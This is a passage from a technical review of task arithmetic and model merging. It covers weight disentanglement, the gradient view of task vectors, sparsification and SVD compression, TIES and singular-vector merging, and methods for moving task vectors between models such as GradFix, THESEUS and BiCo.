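| Base model, unedited | 48.4 | 48.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary task vectors | 71.4 | 24.0 | 85.1 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary vectors in the linear approximation | 57.1 | 14.8 | 75.2 | 12.1 |
| Vectors from linearized fine-tuning | 76.5 | 10.9 | 88.5 | 7.9 |

If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, the second and third rows would be nearly the same, but addition lost 14.3 points in the smaller model and 9.9 in the larger one. Ordinary task arithmetic therefore depends partly on non-linear effects. The linear version had weaker specialists, but mixing them caused less interference and preserved more of what each could do. In ViT-B/32, the linear version's normalised accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary network.

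Linearized fine-tuning recovers most of the specialists' accuracy and keeps the separation. It removes interactions between vectors, though it doesn't by itself stop one task's vector from directly changing outputs on another task's inputs. For that, the base model's gradients matter. After linearized fine-tuning on examples $x_\nu$, the change in output for a new input $x$ is a weighted sum of the terms

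$$k(x_\nu, x) = \nabla_\theta f(x_\nu;\ \theta_{\text{pre}}) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

This function $k$ is the neural tangent kernel. If satellite photographs and photographs of cars depend on different weights, their gradients have little in common, $k$ is near zero, and training on one set barely changes the outputs on the other. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for this pattern in CLIP by breaking the kernel into its basic components (eigenfunctions), and found that the components the model used for satellite photographs were much stronger on those photographs than on cars. They add that components do not always need to be localised in this way, because components can also cancel each other outside their own task.

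Linearized fine-tuning improved addition by at most 5.8 points, in a middle-sized CLIP model, and by 3.4 points in the largest. Liu and colleagues later found that it can also double memory use and make training two to three times slower. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found larger models more disentangled, so vectors may interact less in those models even without linearized fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) strengthens disentanglement in a different way, by training only the attention modules.

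### Where the separation comes from

Disentanglement is not a general property of neural networks. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 from random weights on each of the eight tasks, the resulting models averaged 48.5% accuracy. Adding all eight task vectors to the initial weights gave a model that scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. They concluded that disentanglement emerges during pre-training. But training from scratch probably moves the weights much further than fine-tuning does, which would make interference worse, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of pre-training.

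CLIP learns from pictures paired with text, so language may be what separates the tasks. In *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024) tested vision models trained on pictures with class labels or on unlabelled pictures. Such models can't build a final layer from class names, so the researchers trained one for each task while the rest of the model was frozen (linear probing). They then froze that layer and fine-tuned the rest.

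All the models showed disentanglement around their pre-trained weights. It was weaker in models trained on unlabelled images and strongest in CLIP, which was also trained on far more data. Disentanglement therefore doesn't require language supervision, but the test doesn't separate the effect of that supervision from the effect of CLIP's larger dataset.

Adding task vectors helped much less than the combined accuracies suggest. A model trained on the labelled dataset ImageNet-21k scored 80.7% with linear probing (training only the new final layers), 81.7% after adding the sum of task vectors, and 91.7% with separate specialists. Across all the models, adding the vectors gained between 0 and 3.6 points over linear probing. The best coefficient was never above 0.15, and it was zero for DINO, one of the models trained on unlabelled pictures. A model can therefore be disentangled close to its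 starting point and still gain almost nothing from task addition, because the useful changes lie too far from that point.

#### Features that serve one task

What would a base model have to be like for its tasks to separate? Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose that it would use different internal features for different tasks. Their proof relies on the first-order approximation. Write $J(x)$ for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Adding the vector $\tau_j$ for another task $j$ changes the output on an input $x$ from task $t$ by $\tau_j \cdot J(x)$, so disentanglement requires

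$$\tau_j \cdot J(x) = 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{D}_t$$

According to *CrossMean* (2026), Yoshida and colleagues had already used this product to indicate interference. Unlike the cosine between two task vectors, the product takes the inputs into account.

Liu and colleagues treat each column $w_k$ of a weight matrix as extracting one feature, and split the product into one term per feature:

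$$\tau_j \cdot J(x) = \sum_k (\tau_j)_k \cdot \nabla_{w_k} f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

Suppose no feature matters to both task $j$ and task $t$. If feature $k$ doesn't matter to task $j$, fine-tuning on task $j$ barely changes the feature's weights, so $(\tau_j)_k$ is about zero. If feature $k$ does matter to task $j$, it doesn't matter to task $t$, so the gradient with respect to those weights is about zero on an input from task $t$. Every term is therefore about zero.

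Disentanglement could arise this way, but real tasks share features, such as the edges and curves found in both road signs and house numbers. Liu and colleagues accept that complete specialisation is rare, and they have only indirect evidence for partial specialisation. They prove that specialised features would give the weight matrices orthogonal blocks of columns, and find that the angles between columns in a CLIP model cluster sharply around 90 degrees. But random vectors with several hundred entries also lie close to 90 degrees apart, so the clustering is weak evidence that the features serve separate tasks.

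They also penalised non-orthogonal weight changes during fine-tuning. This raised ViT-B/32's combined accuracy on eight tasks from 70.3% to 73.4%, and its normalised accuracy from 77.6% to 93.9%. Much of the rise in normalised accuracy comes from weaker specialists rather than less interference, because the two measures together imply that the specialists' average accuracy fell from roughly 91% to 78%. The penalty also limits the size of the weight changes, so the gain can't be attributed to their angles alone.

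### Task vectors as gradients

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, start from how fine-tuning produces the vector. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Let $L_t$ be the average loss on task $t$ and $\eta$ the learning rate, and suppose that fine-tuning consists of one step computed from the whole dataset (a full batch). Then

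$$\theta_{\text{ft}}^t = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \eta \nabla L_t(\theta_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau_t = -\eta \nabla L_t(\theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The task vector is the negative gradient times the learning rate. Adding several such vectors gives

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda \sum_t \tau_t = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\eta\, \nabla \Big(\sum_t L_t\Big)(\theta_{\text{pre}})$$

which is exactly one step of joint training on all the tasks with learning rate $\lambda\eta$. The scaling coefficient simply changes the size of the joint step. By the same equation, subtracting the vector is one step of gradient ascent. This may help explain why Ilharco and colleagues got good results from moving only part of the way towards the gradient-ascent model.

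The match is no longer exact after the first step. Each specialist now computes its next gradient at its own weights, whereas joint training computes all the gradients at shared weights. Let $g_t$ be the gradient for task $t$ at the base model and $H_t$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After two steps, the difference between task arithmetic and joint training is approximately

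$$\theta_{\text{arithmetic}} - \theta_{\text{joint}} \approx \lambda\eta^2 \sum_t H_t \Big(g_t - \lambda \sum_s g_s\Big)$$

Apart from the factor $\eta$, the bracket is the difference between one specialist's first step and the joint step. Zhou and colleagues prove that for any number of steps, the gap is $\eta^2$ times a curvature term of this kind, plus terms of order $\eta^3$. A smaller learning rate therefore reduces the gap if the number of steps stays the same. But their upper bound on the curvature term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so taking twice as many steps of half the size does little to lower the bound on the gap. The bound applies only to simple feed-forward networks, not to transformers.

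Zhou and colleagues found, on seven image datasets, that merging models after one epoch (one pass through the training data) worked about as well as merging models trained to convergence. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient magnitude, and the gradients of the first five epochs had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. Later training seems to continue in much the same direction, which improves the individual models but not necessarily the merged one.

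However, an epoch in the theorem is a single update, because each update uses the full batch. In normal training, an epoch over 10,000 images in minibatches of 100 takes 100 updates, and every update after the first starts from weights that have already moved. The random choice of minibatches also adds noise. So at best, only the approximate result applies to even a single epoch of ordinary fine-tuning.

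Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, break the equality even sooner. Suppose two tasks have gradients of 10 and −1 for the same weight. Adam's first steps for the two tasks are about the same size but in opposite directions, so they cancel when added, while a joint Adam step would follow the larger gradient. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't exactly cover minibatch training or Adam, and suggest treating both as approximations.

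Their experiment also fits the disentanglement account, because a model trained for only one epoch stays closer to the base, where Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the least interference. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives more specific support for the gradient account. It tests which properties of model pairs predict how well they merge. Most predictors varied with the architecture and the merging method, but measures of whether the two tasks' gradients agree were the most consistent across five methods. *Will it Merge?* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models merge better when the base model already did well on their training data. Such a base model may need only a small change, which would keep both the gradient approximation and the linear approximation accurate.

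### Aligned, irrelevant and contradictory tasks

Even perfect joint training can't satisfy two tasks that demand opposite answers to the same question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, therefore made the relation between tasks the centre of their theory. They analyse a transformer with one layer and one attention head that sorts inputs into two classes. In each task, the label depends on whether a pattern $\mu$ or its opposite $-\mu$ appears more often among the tokens. The correlation between two tasks is

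$$\alpha = \mu_1 \cdot \mu_2$$

where both patterns have length 1. The tasks are aligned if $\alpha$ is positive, irrelevant to each other if it is zero, and contradictory if it is negative. Li and colleagues add the first task vector with a coefficient of 1 and the second with a coefficient of $\lambda$. They prove sufficient conditions for two outcomes:

- **Addition.** The model handles both tasks if they are irrelevant or aligned and $\lambda$ is at least about $1 - \alpha$. Aligned tasks need less of the second vector because the first already helps. For contradictory tasks, they find no coefficient that works.
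- **Negation.** The model keeps the first task and fails the second if the tasks are irrelevant and $\lambda$ is zero or negative, or if they are contradictory and $\lambda$ is negative within limits. For aligned tasks, a suitable coefficient exists only when the alignment is weak.

The coefficient can't be arbitrarily large in either direction, since the error on the first task can grow with its size.

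Li and colleagues checked these predictions with a pre-trained vision transformer that had to decide whether coloured digits were odd or even. In the first task, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. They varied the colours in the second task to make it irrelevant (random colours), aligned (a similar colour rule) or contradictory (the opposite rule), and picked the best coefficient for each purpose:

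| Relation between tasks | Estimated correlation | After addition: task 1 / task 2 (%) | After negation: task 1 / task 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.16 | 91.8 / 88.4 | 95.0 / 50.3 |
| Aligned | 0.89 | 95.6 / 92.5 | 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Contradictory | −0.85 | 79.5 / 62.5 | 94.2 / 5.0 |

Both operations worked only for the irrelevant tasks. The 5.0% in the last row is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the model hasn't simply forgotten the task. Accuracy on handwritten digits was also far below chance in Ilharco and colleagues' negation test.

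The same pattern appeared in a language model, where subtracting a vector for one book reduced the model's ability to reproduce another nearly as much. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter book. A score for reproducing the text fell by 37% on that book, 35% on the second Harry Potter book and 15% on *Pride and Prejudice*.

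#### New tasks and analogies

For a task with no vector of its own, Li and colleagues suppose that its pattern overlaps with the patterns of known tasks by amounts $\gamma_i$, and that the known patterns are orthogonal to each other. A combination of task vectors with coefficients $\lambda_i$ provably solves the new task if, for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \gamma_i \geq 1 + c, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i \gamma_i^2 \geq 1 + c, \qquad |\lambda_i|\,\beta \leq c$$

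where $\beta$ is a small error term. At least one known task must overlap with the new one. With a single known task, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $c = 0.1$, the coefficient must be at least 1.72. Weaker overlap demands a larger coefficient, until the third condition rules it out.

The theorem does not directly prove that analogies work. In the Amazon and Yelp example, the relation between four tasks determined which vectors to add and subtract, whereas the theorem allows any coefficients that meet its conditions. Li and colleagues say their own test differs from the analogies of Ilharco and colleagues. In that test, two coloured-digit vectors with coefficients 1.2 and −0.6 gave 91.7% on a third task, compared with 88.1% for the first specialist alone and 92.2% for fine-tuning on the task itself. They found these coefficients by trying many pairs on the target task, which requires labels. They had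 to replace $1 + c$ with $0.2 + c$ to compare the theory with the results, so the experiment supports the general shape of the conditions more than their exact values.

Real failures can be harder to predict than these examples. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes "merging collapse", in which certain combinations of specialist models perform catastrophically whichever merging method people use. Contradictory tasks could be one cause, but the models may instead have stored compatible skills in incompatible ways, so a collapse alone doesn't show that the tasks conflict.

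### What the explanations imply about internals

Weight disentanglement describes a model's outputs, so it is compatible with many internal mechanisms. Two tasks could use separate features, or share features whose effects cancel. The gradient account constrains the mechanism even less. After one gradient step, a task vector is a change to the base model's weights that reduces the loss, with a nonzero entry for every weight that could help. This can happen even if the base model has no representation of the task for the vector to strengthen.

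Liu et al. and Li et al. make more specific claims. Liu et al.'s proof assumes both separate features and the first-order approximation. CLIP performs worse under that approximation, which shows that the approximation leaves out part of what ordinary task vectors do. Li et al. keep the non-linearity and show that, in their model, fine-tuning concentrates attention on the task's pattern and aligns a constant fraction of the rows in the MLP's weight change with that pattern or its opposite. However, their proof covers only a single layer with one pattern per task.

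The two theories and the experiments also differ on where the separation comes from. In Li and colleagues' proof, task arithmetic works even when the model starts from random weights, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that it fails in real vision transformers that start from random weights. This is possibly because the proof's simplified inputs already contain a clean, separate pattern for each task. A real network receives only pixels, so it first has to learn features that distinguish a traffic sign from a handwritten digit, and models that learn those features separately from random weights may not arrange them in the same way.

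## How small can a weight task vector be made, and can it be combined or moved to another model?

Most entries in a weight task vector contribute little to the task. Discarding them saves storage and can reduce interference with other tasks, because the vector then changes fewer weights. Moving a vector to a different base model is harder, because it requires first adapting the vector to that model's weights.

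### Keeping some of the entries

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) kept only the largest 20% of entries in the task vectors for eleven tasks and set the rest to zero, which returns those weights to their base values. Average performance was about the same as with the full vectors.

DARE, which drops entries and rescales the rest, ignores their size. As *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) describes it, the method drops a random portion of the entries and enlarges the others to preserve the expected magnitude. If $p$ is the share dropped, each entry becomes

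$$\hat{\tau}_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ \tau_i / (1-p) & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

and its average value is still $\tau_i$. With $p = 0.9$, one entry in ten survives, at ten times its original size.

This can work because each unit adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, so random errors partly cancel. Suppose 4,096 entries each push a unit's output in the same direction by $s$. The full change is $4096s$, and dropping 90% of the entries adds a random error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9/0.1} \times \sqrt{4096}\,s = 192s$, or about 5% of the change. But if the entries push in random directions, the full change is typically only about $64s$, and the error is three times as large as the change. Random dropping therefore depends on many small changes pushing in the same direction.

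TIES and DARE cut a vector down after training. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, decide before training which weights may change. Their method, TaLoS, aims to meet the first-order condition for disentanglement, which depends on the model's gradients on inputs from other tasks. A person training on one task usually has no data from the others and can't check those gradients. Iurada and colleagues therefore look for weights whose gradients are small on every task, and give each weight $j$ a sensitivity score:

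$$F_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_i;\ \theta_{\text{pre}})}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

The score, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the probabilities of the model's answers. The answers $y$ come from the model's own predictions, so computing the score requires example inputs but no labels. TaLoS then fine-tunes only the weights with the lowest scores and freezes the rest.

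Iurada and colleagues checked whether one task's data can identify such weights for all tasks. They set the 10% of weights with the lowest scores on one task to zero, and the model kept its original performance on every task.

However, if the gradients were exactly zero, the vector would have no first-order effect on its own task either. TaLoS needs gradients small enough to protect other tasks but large enough to learn from, and the pruning test doesn't show that such a range exists. The better evidence is Iurada and colleagues' report that TaLoS outperformed existing methods in both addition and negation, without the extra computation of linearized fine-tuning.

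### Keeping some of the directions

Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) found that adding only the linear layers' part of the task vector to the pretrained model makes it perform about as well as the fully fine-tuned model. Each linear layer's part of the task vector is also a matrix, which people can compress as a whole instead of choosing which entries to keep.

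Let $\Delta$ be the change that fine-tuning made to one weight matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as a sum of simple components:

$$\Delta = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each component multiplies the amount of the layer's input along the direction $v_k$ by $\sigma_k$ and adds the result to the output along the direction $u_k$. The $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the task singular vectors. Truncation keeps the $r$ components with the largest $\sigma_k$, which gives the closest rank-$r$ matrix to $\Delta$ in squared error. If the $\sigma_k$ are 10, 3 and 1, the first component accounts for $100/110$, or 91%, of the squared size of $\Delta$.

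A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 is typical of a language model with about 7 billion weights. At rank 16, it requires 16 vectors $u_k$, 16 vectors $v_k$ and 16 values $\sigma_k$, or $16 \times (4096 + 4096 + 1) = 131{,}088$ numbers. At two bytes per number, the options compare as follows:

| What someone stores for the layer | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference | 16,777,216 | 33.6 MB |
| Largest 20% of entries, with one bit per position to mark them | 3,355,443 | 8.8 MB |
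| Random 10% of entries, with a seed to recreate the positions | 1,677,722 | 3.4 MB |
| Rank 16 | 131,088 | 0.26 MB |

The rank-16 version is 128 times smaller than the full difference. At that ratio, the 12-gigabyte task vector for GPT-J would shrink to about 0.1 gigabytes. Someone could then store one base model plus a small file for each task.

How much accuracy survives truncation depends on how quickly the singular values $\sigma_k$ fall. They can be expected to fall quickly because the gradient of a weight matrix for one input vector is a column times a row, which has rank one. A sum of many such products could still have full rank, but *Model Merging* notes that gradients are close to low-rank in practice and argues that task vectors inherit this property. However, *No Task Left Behind* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the bottom singular components hold noise or "long-tail information",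 so truncation may preserve the average score while damaging rare cases.

### Resolving conflicts before adding

#### Trimming and electing signs

TIES tries to stop task vectors from cancelling each other at individual weights. It has three steps:

1. **Trim.** Keep the largest entries of each task vector, usually 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining positive changes and the remaining negative ones, and choose the sign with the larger total.
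3. **Merge.** Average only the nonzero changes that have the chosen sign. Multiply the result by a scaling coefficient and add it to the base model.

The earlier two-weight model had task vectors $\tau_A = (0.4, 0.1)$ and $\tau_B = (-0.1, 0.5)$, which have opposite signs at the first weight. Trimming each vector to its larger entry gives $(0.4, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, which no longer conflict. The merged vector is $(0.4, 0.5)$, which keeps each task's main change at full size. Averaging the untrimmed vectors gives $(0.15, 0.3)$.

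Trimming can't remove every conflict. Suppose three tasks change one weight by $0.5$, $-0.2$ and $-0.4$, and all three changes survive trimming. The negative total is larger, 0.6 against 0.5, so TIES discards the positive change and averages the other two, giving $-0.3$. A plain average would change the weight by only $-0.03$. TIES preserves a useful change for two of the tasks, but it moves the weight in the wrong direction for the task that had changed it most.

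Yadav and colleagues found that sign conflicts occur even between two models, including models trained on the same task, and become more common as more models are merged. They compared TIES with plain addition, first with settings chosen on validation data and then with fixed settings:

| Model | Addition, tuned (%) | TIES, tuned (%) | Addition, fixed (%) | TIES, fixed (%) | Separate specialists (%) |
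|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 73.2 | 73.9 | 73.2 | 69.7 | 82.8 |
| T5-large | 73.3 | 76.9 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 88.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 70.1 | 73.6 | 60.4 | 72.4 | 90.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 94.2 |

With tuning, TIES gained between 0.7 and 3.6 points, but most of the gap to the specialists remained. Its largest advantage was 12 points, on ViT-B/32 with fixed settings. That advantage came mostly from a poorly chosen coefficient for plain addition, since tuning the coefficient improved plain addition by almost 10 points.

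#### Separating singular vectors

Opposite signs at a weight are only a rough guide to whether two tasks interfere, because the effect of changing a weight also depends on the inputs. Task Singular Vector Merging (TSV-Merge) instead uses the directions that two tasks share within a layer. It keeps the top singular components of each task's matrix of weight changes for that layer, makes the singular vectors of different tasks perpendicular, and adds the results.

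For example, suppose task A's main component responds to inputs along $(1, 0)$ and task B's to inputs along $(0.6, 0.8)$. An input along A's direction then also triggers B's change at 0.6 of its full strength. If the two directions are replaced with the nearest perpendicular pair, $(0.95, -0.32)$ and $(0.32, 0.95)$, the same input triggers A's change at 0.95 of full strength and B's at 0.32. This roughly halves the interference but doesn't remove it, because task A's inputs still lie along the original direction.

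Comparing whole task vectors can miss this kind of overlap. According to *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, *No Task Left Behind* found that two task vectors can have a small overall cosine similarity even when their top singular directions overlap substantially, and that this similarity only weakly predicts the benefit of merging. *AdaRank* (2025) adds that truncation alone doesn't solve the problem, because each task is decomposed separately and the remaining components can still be correlated across tasks.

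#### Results on large language models

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested whether these refinements help with models that people publish. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. They then merged random subsets of 2 to 10 versions, as well as all 12, and scored the results on 16 benchmarks. They compared six methods: plain addition, TIES, Model Stock (which moves the base model towards the average of the fine-tuned versions), and three methods based on singular vectors.

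Plain addition was the only method that reliably beat both the base model and every fine-tuned version that went into the merge, but the gain was generally below 1%. TIES and Model Stock performed close to the base model, and the singular-vector methods typically brought no notable improvement. There were exceptions on single benchmarks. For example, merging all 12 versions with one of the singular-vector methods improved a 3-billion-weight Llama model by 13.07% on PROST, a test of physical reasoning.

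These results are compatible with those of Yadav and colleagues, who asked how much of several specialists' skill one model could keep. Hitit and colleagues set a harder goal by asking whether merging unrelated and possibly conflicting versions makes a model better in general. Their settings may also have favoured addition. They used a coefficient of 1 for addition but 0.1 for TIES, which also averages the changes instead of summing them, so the TIES models could hardly move far from the base. However, they chose these settings in a separate test, so a larger coefficient for TIES presumably didn't help. Plain addition is therefore the sensible method to try first when merging published language models.

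### Why a vector does not fit another base model

A layer might have one unit that responds to fur and another that responds to wheels. Swapping the two units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes, so two training runs can easily produce opposite orders. A task vector that strengthens the fur unit in one network would then strengthen the wheel unit in the other. Real networks can also spread a feature over many units, and then their coordinates may differ by a rotation as well as a change of order.

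Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, found evidence of such a mismatch. They compared two CLIP models with the same architecture, ViT-B/16, trained on different image collections. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two models agree on which inputs are similar, was high across the layers. But the cosine similarity between the two models' activations for the same image was extremely low. Rotating one model's activations to fit the other's raised the cosine similarity substantially and kept CKA high. The two models seem to represent images with much the same structure but in different coordinates.

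### Filtering with the new model's gradients

GradFix, which Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, introduced, doesn't try to match the coordinates. It keeps the parts of the old vector that should help the new model and discards the rest. Let $\tau_A$ be the task vector from the old model A, and $g$ the gradient of the task's loss in the new model B. Moving a weight against the gradient reduces the loss, so GradFix keeps an entry only if it has the opposite sign to the gradient:

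$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sign}(\tau_{A,i}) = \mathrm{sign}(-g_i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \theta_B^{\text{new}} = \theta_B + \alpha\,(m \odot \tau_A)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\alpha$ is the scaling coefficient. If $\tau_A = (0.4, -0.3, 0.2)$ and $g = (-1, -2, 0.5)$, GradFix keeps only the first entry of $\tau_A$. GradFix estimates the gradient signs from a few labelled examples by computing a gradient for each example and taking the majority sign at each weight.

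To first order, the change in loss is

$$g \cdot \alpha\,(m \odot \tau_A) = -\alpha \sum_i m_i\, |g_i|\, |\tau_{A,i}| \leq 0$$

so a small enough step can't increase the loss. However, this guarantee holds for any vector passed through the mask, even a random one, so it doesn't show that the old vector contributes knowledge of the task.

A comparison by Rinaldi and colleagues suggests that much of the useful information comes from the new model. A variant called sign forcing keeps only the sizes of the old vector's entries and takes every sign from the new model's gradients. With one labelled example per class, it averaged 64.2% on five image tasks, compared with 64.5% for GradFix, so the old vector's signs added almost nothing. The sizes of its entries may still have helped, and passing a random vector of the same magnitude through the mask would show how much.

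GradFix also worked between two T5 models whose training differed more. Rinaldi and colleagues moved vectors from T5v1.1 to FLAN-T5, which is instruction-tuned, using 50 labelled examples per class on five language tasks. FLAN-T5 averaged 43.5% on its own, 42.1% with plain addition, 42.3% after fine-tuning on the same examples and 58.5% with GradFix. Fine-tuning on the full datasets reached 89.4%.

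GradFix can also move several tasks at once. Rinaldi and colleagues merged five task vectors from one CLIP model and then applied a single mask. The resulting model averaged 65.0% when they merged by plain addition and 66.0% when they used TIES, while moving each task into its own model averaged 65.9%. Masking the vectors before merging them did worse, perhaps because it discards entries that would have complemented each other.

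### Rotating the vector into the new coordinates

GradFix needs two models with matrices of the same shape. THESEUS, from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, also works when the new model is wider. It runs the same inputs through both models and records the activations entering and leaving each linear layer. It then finds the rotation that best maps model A's activations onto model B's, once for the inputs and once for the outputs. For the inputs, the problem is

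$$\min_{T_{\text{in}}} \lVert H_A T_{\text{in}} - H_B \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad T_{\text{in}} T_{\text{in}}^\top = I$$

where each row of $H_A$ and $H_B$ holds the activations for one token. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and an SVD solves it directly. When B is wider, $T_{\text{in}}$ places A's coordinates inside a larger space without stretching them. The translated change to the layer is

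$$\tau_B = T_{\text{out}}^\top\, \tau_A\, T_{\text{in}}$$

In the example with fur and wheels, both maps would swap the two coordinates:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The change now applies to the second unit, which is where the new model has its fur feature.

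Rinaldi and colleagues used THESEUS to move task vectors from a ViT-B/16 to a wider version, finding the rotations with 320 images. Average accuracy on eight tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.4%, while padding the old vector with zeros to fit the new shape gave 58.5%. Full fine-tuning reached 90.4%, so THESEUS achieved about 30% of the gain from fine-tuning. Finding the rotations doesn't require labels, but choosing the scaling coefficient on validation data does.

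THESEUS could even move vectors to a model with twice as many layers. Rinaldi and colleagues first stretched the smaller model by inserting averaged layers between its existing ones. The stretched model's accuracy fell to 8.5%, but the vectors they computed from it still raised a ViT-L/14's accuracy from 73.6% to 80.2%. Fine-tuning that started with the translated vectors also got as far in 50 steps as it normally did in 150.

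#### Using gradients for the output side

Son and colleagues argue that activations are the wrong guide to a layer's output coordinates. Fine-tuning changes a linear layer by adding up products of the inputs $x_s$ and the gradients $g_s$ at the layer's output:

$$\tau = -\sum_s \eta_s\, g_s^\top x_s$$

Here $s$ counts the training steps, $\eta_s$ is the learning rate, and $x_s$ and $g_s$ are row vectors. A task vector's input side therefore uses the coordinates of the activations, and its output side those of the gradients. Their method, bilinear coordinate alignment (BiCo), finds one rotation that matches the two models' input activations and another that matches their output gradients, then applies the same formula as THESEUS. BiCo needs labelled examples to compute the gradients, but it doesn't need to search for a coefficient.

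An ablation with 100 examples per task supports the argument. Aligning only the input activations gave an accuracy of 61.2%, slightly below the new model's original 62.2%. Aligning only the output gradients gave 70.5%, and aligning both gave 79.7%. Using gradients on both the input and output sides gave only 65.6%, so the benefit doesn't come simply from gradients carrying information about the task.

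#### How the methods compare

All three papers moved vectors between two ViT-B/16 models, from one trained on the DataComp-XL image collection to one trained on LAION-2B. These are the average accuracies on the five image tasks that the papers share:

| Method | One example per class (%) | Five examples per class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New model, unedited | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| Plain addition, tuned coefficient | 54.8 | 54.8 |
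| Few-shot fine-tuning | 59.9 | 65.0 |
| GradFix | 64.5 | 67.6 |
| THESEUS | 64.4 | 67.0 |
| BiCo | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| Full fine-tuning on all the data | 94.7 | 94.7 |

Each method's figures come from the paper that introduced it, and those for plain addition and both kinds of fine-tuning come from the GradFix paper. The small difference between GradFix and THESEUS means little. BiCo's lead is larger, but independent tests have yet to confirm it. When Son and colleagues ran THESEUS, it averaged 59.7% with one example and 61.1% with five. They also reported a much lower figure for plain addition, 41.7%, because they didn't tune the coefficient. Tuning makes plain addition look harmless because it can choose a coefficient near zero, which leaves the model almost unchanged.

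For someone with a few labelled examples, the most important comparison is with few-shot fine-tuning, which only the GradFix paper includes directly. GradFix's advantage over few-shot fine-tuning shrinks from 4.6 points with one example per class to 2.6 with five. The trend is similar in the language tests of THESEUS, where Rinaldi and colleagues moved vectors from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, then trained a new final layer while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The translated vector raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9% with 20 batches of data, and from 81.9% to 85.8% with 100. An old task vector is therefore most useful when there is very little data for the new model.

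BiCo also did better than THESEUS with wider and deeper models. With 100 examples per task, it raised the wider ViT-B/16 from 57.7% to 76.5% and ViT-L/14 from 73.0% to 83.2%. But T5 is the only family of language models in these papers' main experiments, so the earlier question about moving a reasoning vector from Llama to Qwen remains open.

### What different models learn from the same task

Instead of translating the weights, *Platonic Task Arithmetic* compares what fine-tuning does to a model's outputs. Its experiments use six families of CLIP-like models, which turn images and texts into vectors called embeddings. The affinity between an image and a text is the cosine of their embeddings. For a set of images $x_i$ and class descriptions $p_j$, the descriptor of a task is a table of how fine-tuning changed each affinity:

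$$D_{ij} = \cos\big(f_{\text{ft}}(x_i),\, g(p_j)\big) - \cos\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x_i),\, g(p_j)\big)$$

Here $f$ computes the image embeddings and $g$ computes the text embeddings; $g$ stays fixed during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises the affinity between a satellite photograph and "forest" from 0.25 to 0.40, the entry for that pair is 0.15. The table has the same shape for every model, so researchers can compare and add descriptors from different architectures.

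Across eight image tasks, descriptors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.473 for the same task in different models and 0.227 for different tasks in the same model. On average, the changes fine-tuning makes to the outputs therefore depend more on the task than on the model. This doesn't hold for every pair, since the two satellite-image tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.573 within one model, above the same-task average.

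A cosine of 0.473 is also far from full agreement. Suppose each descriptor is the sum of a part $S$ that all models share and a part $E$ that is specific to the model and unrelated to the others. Then

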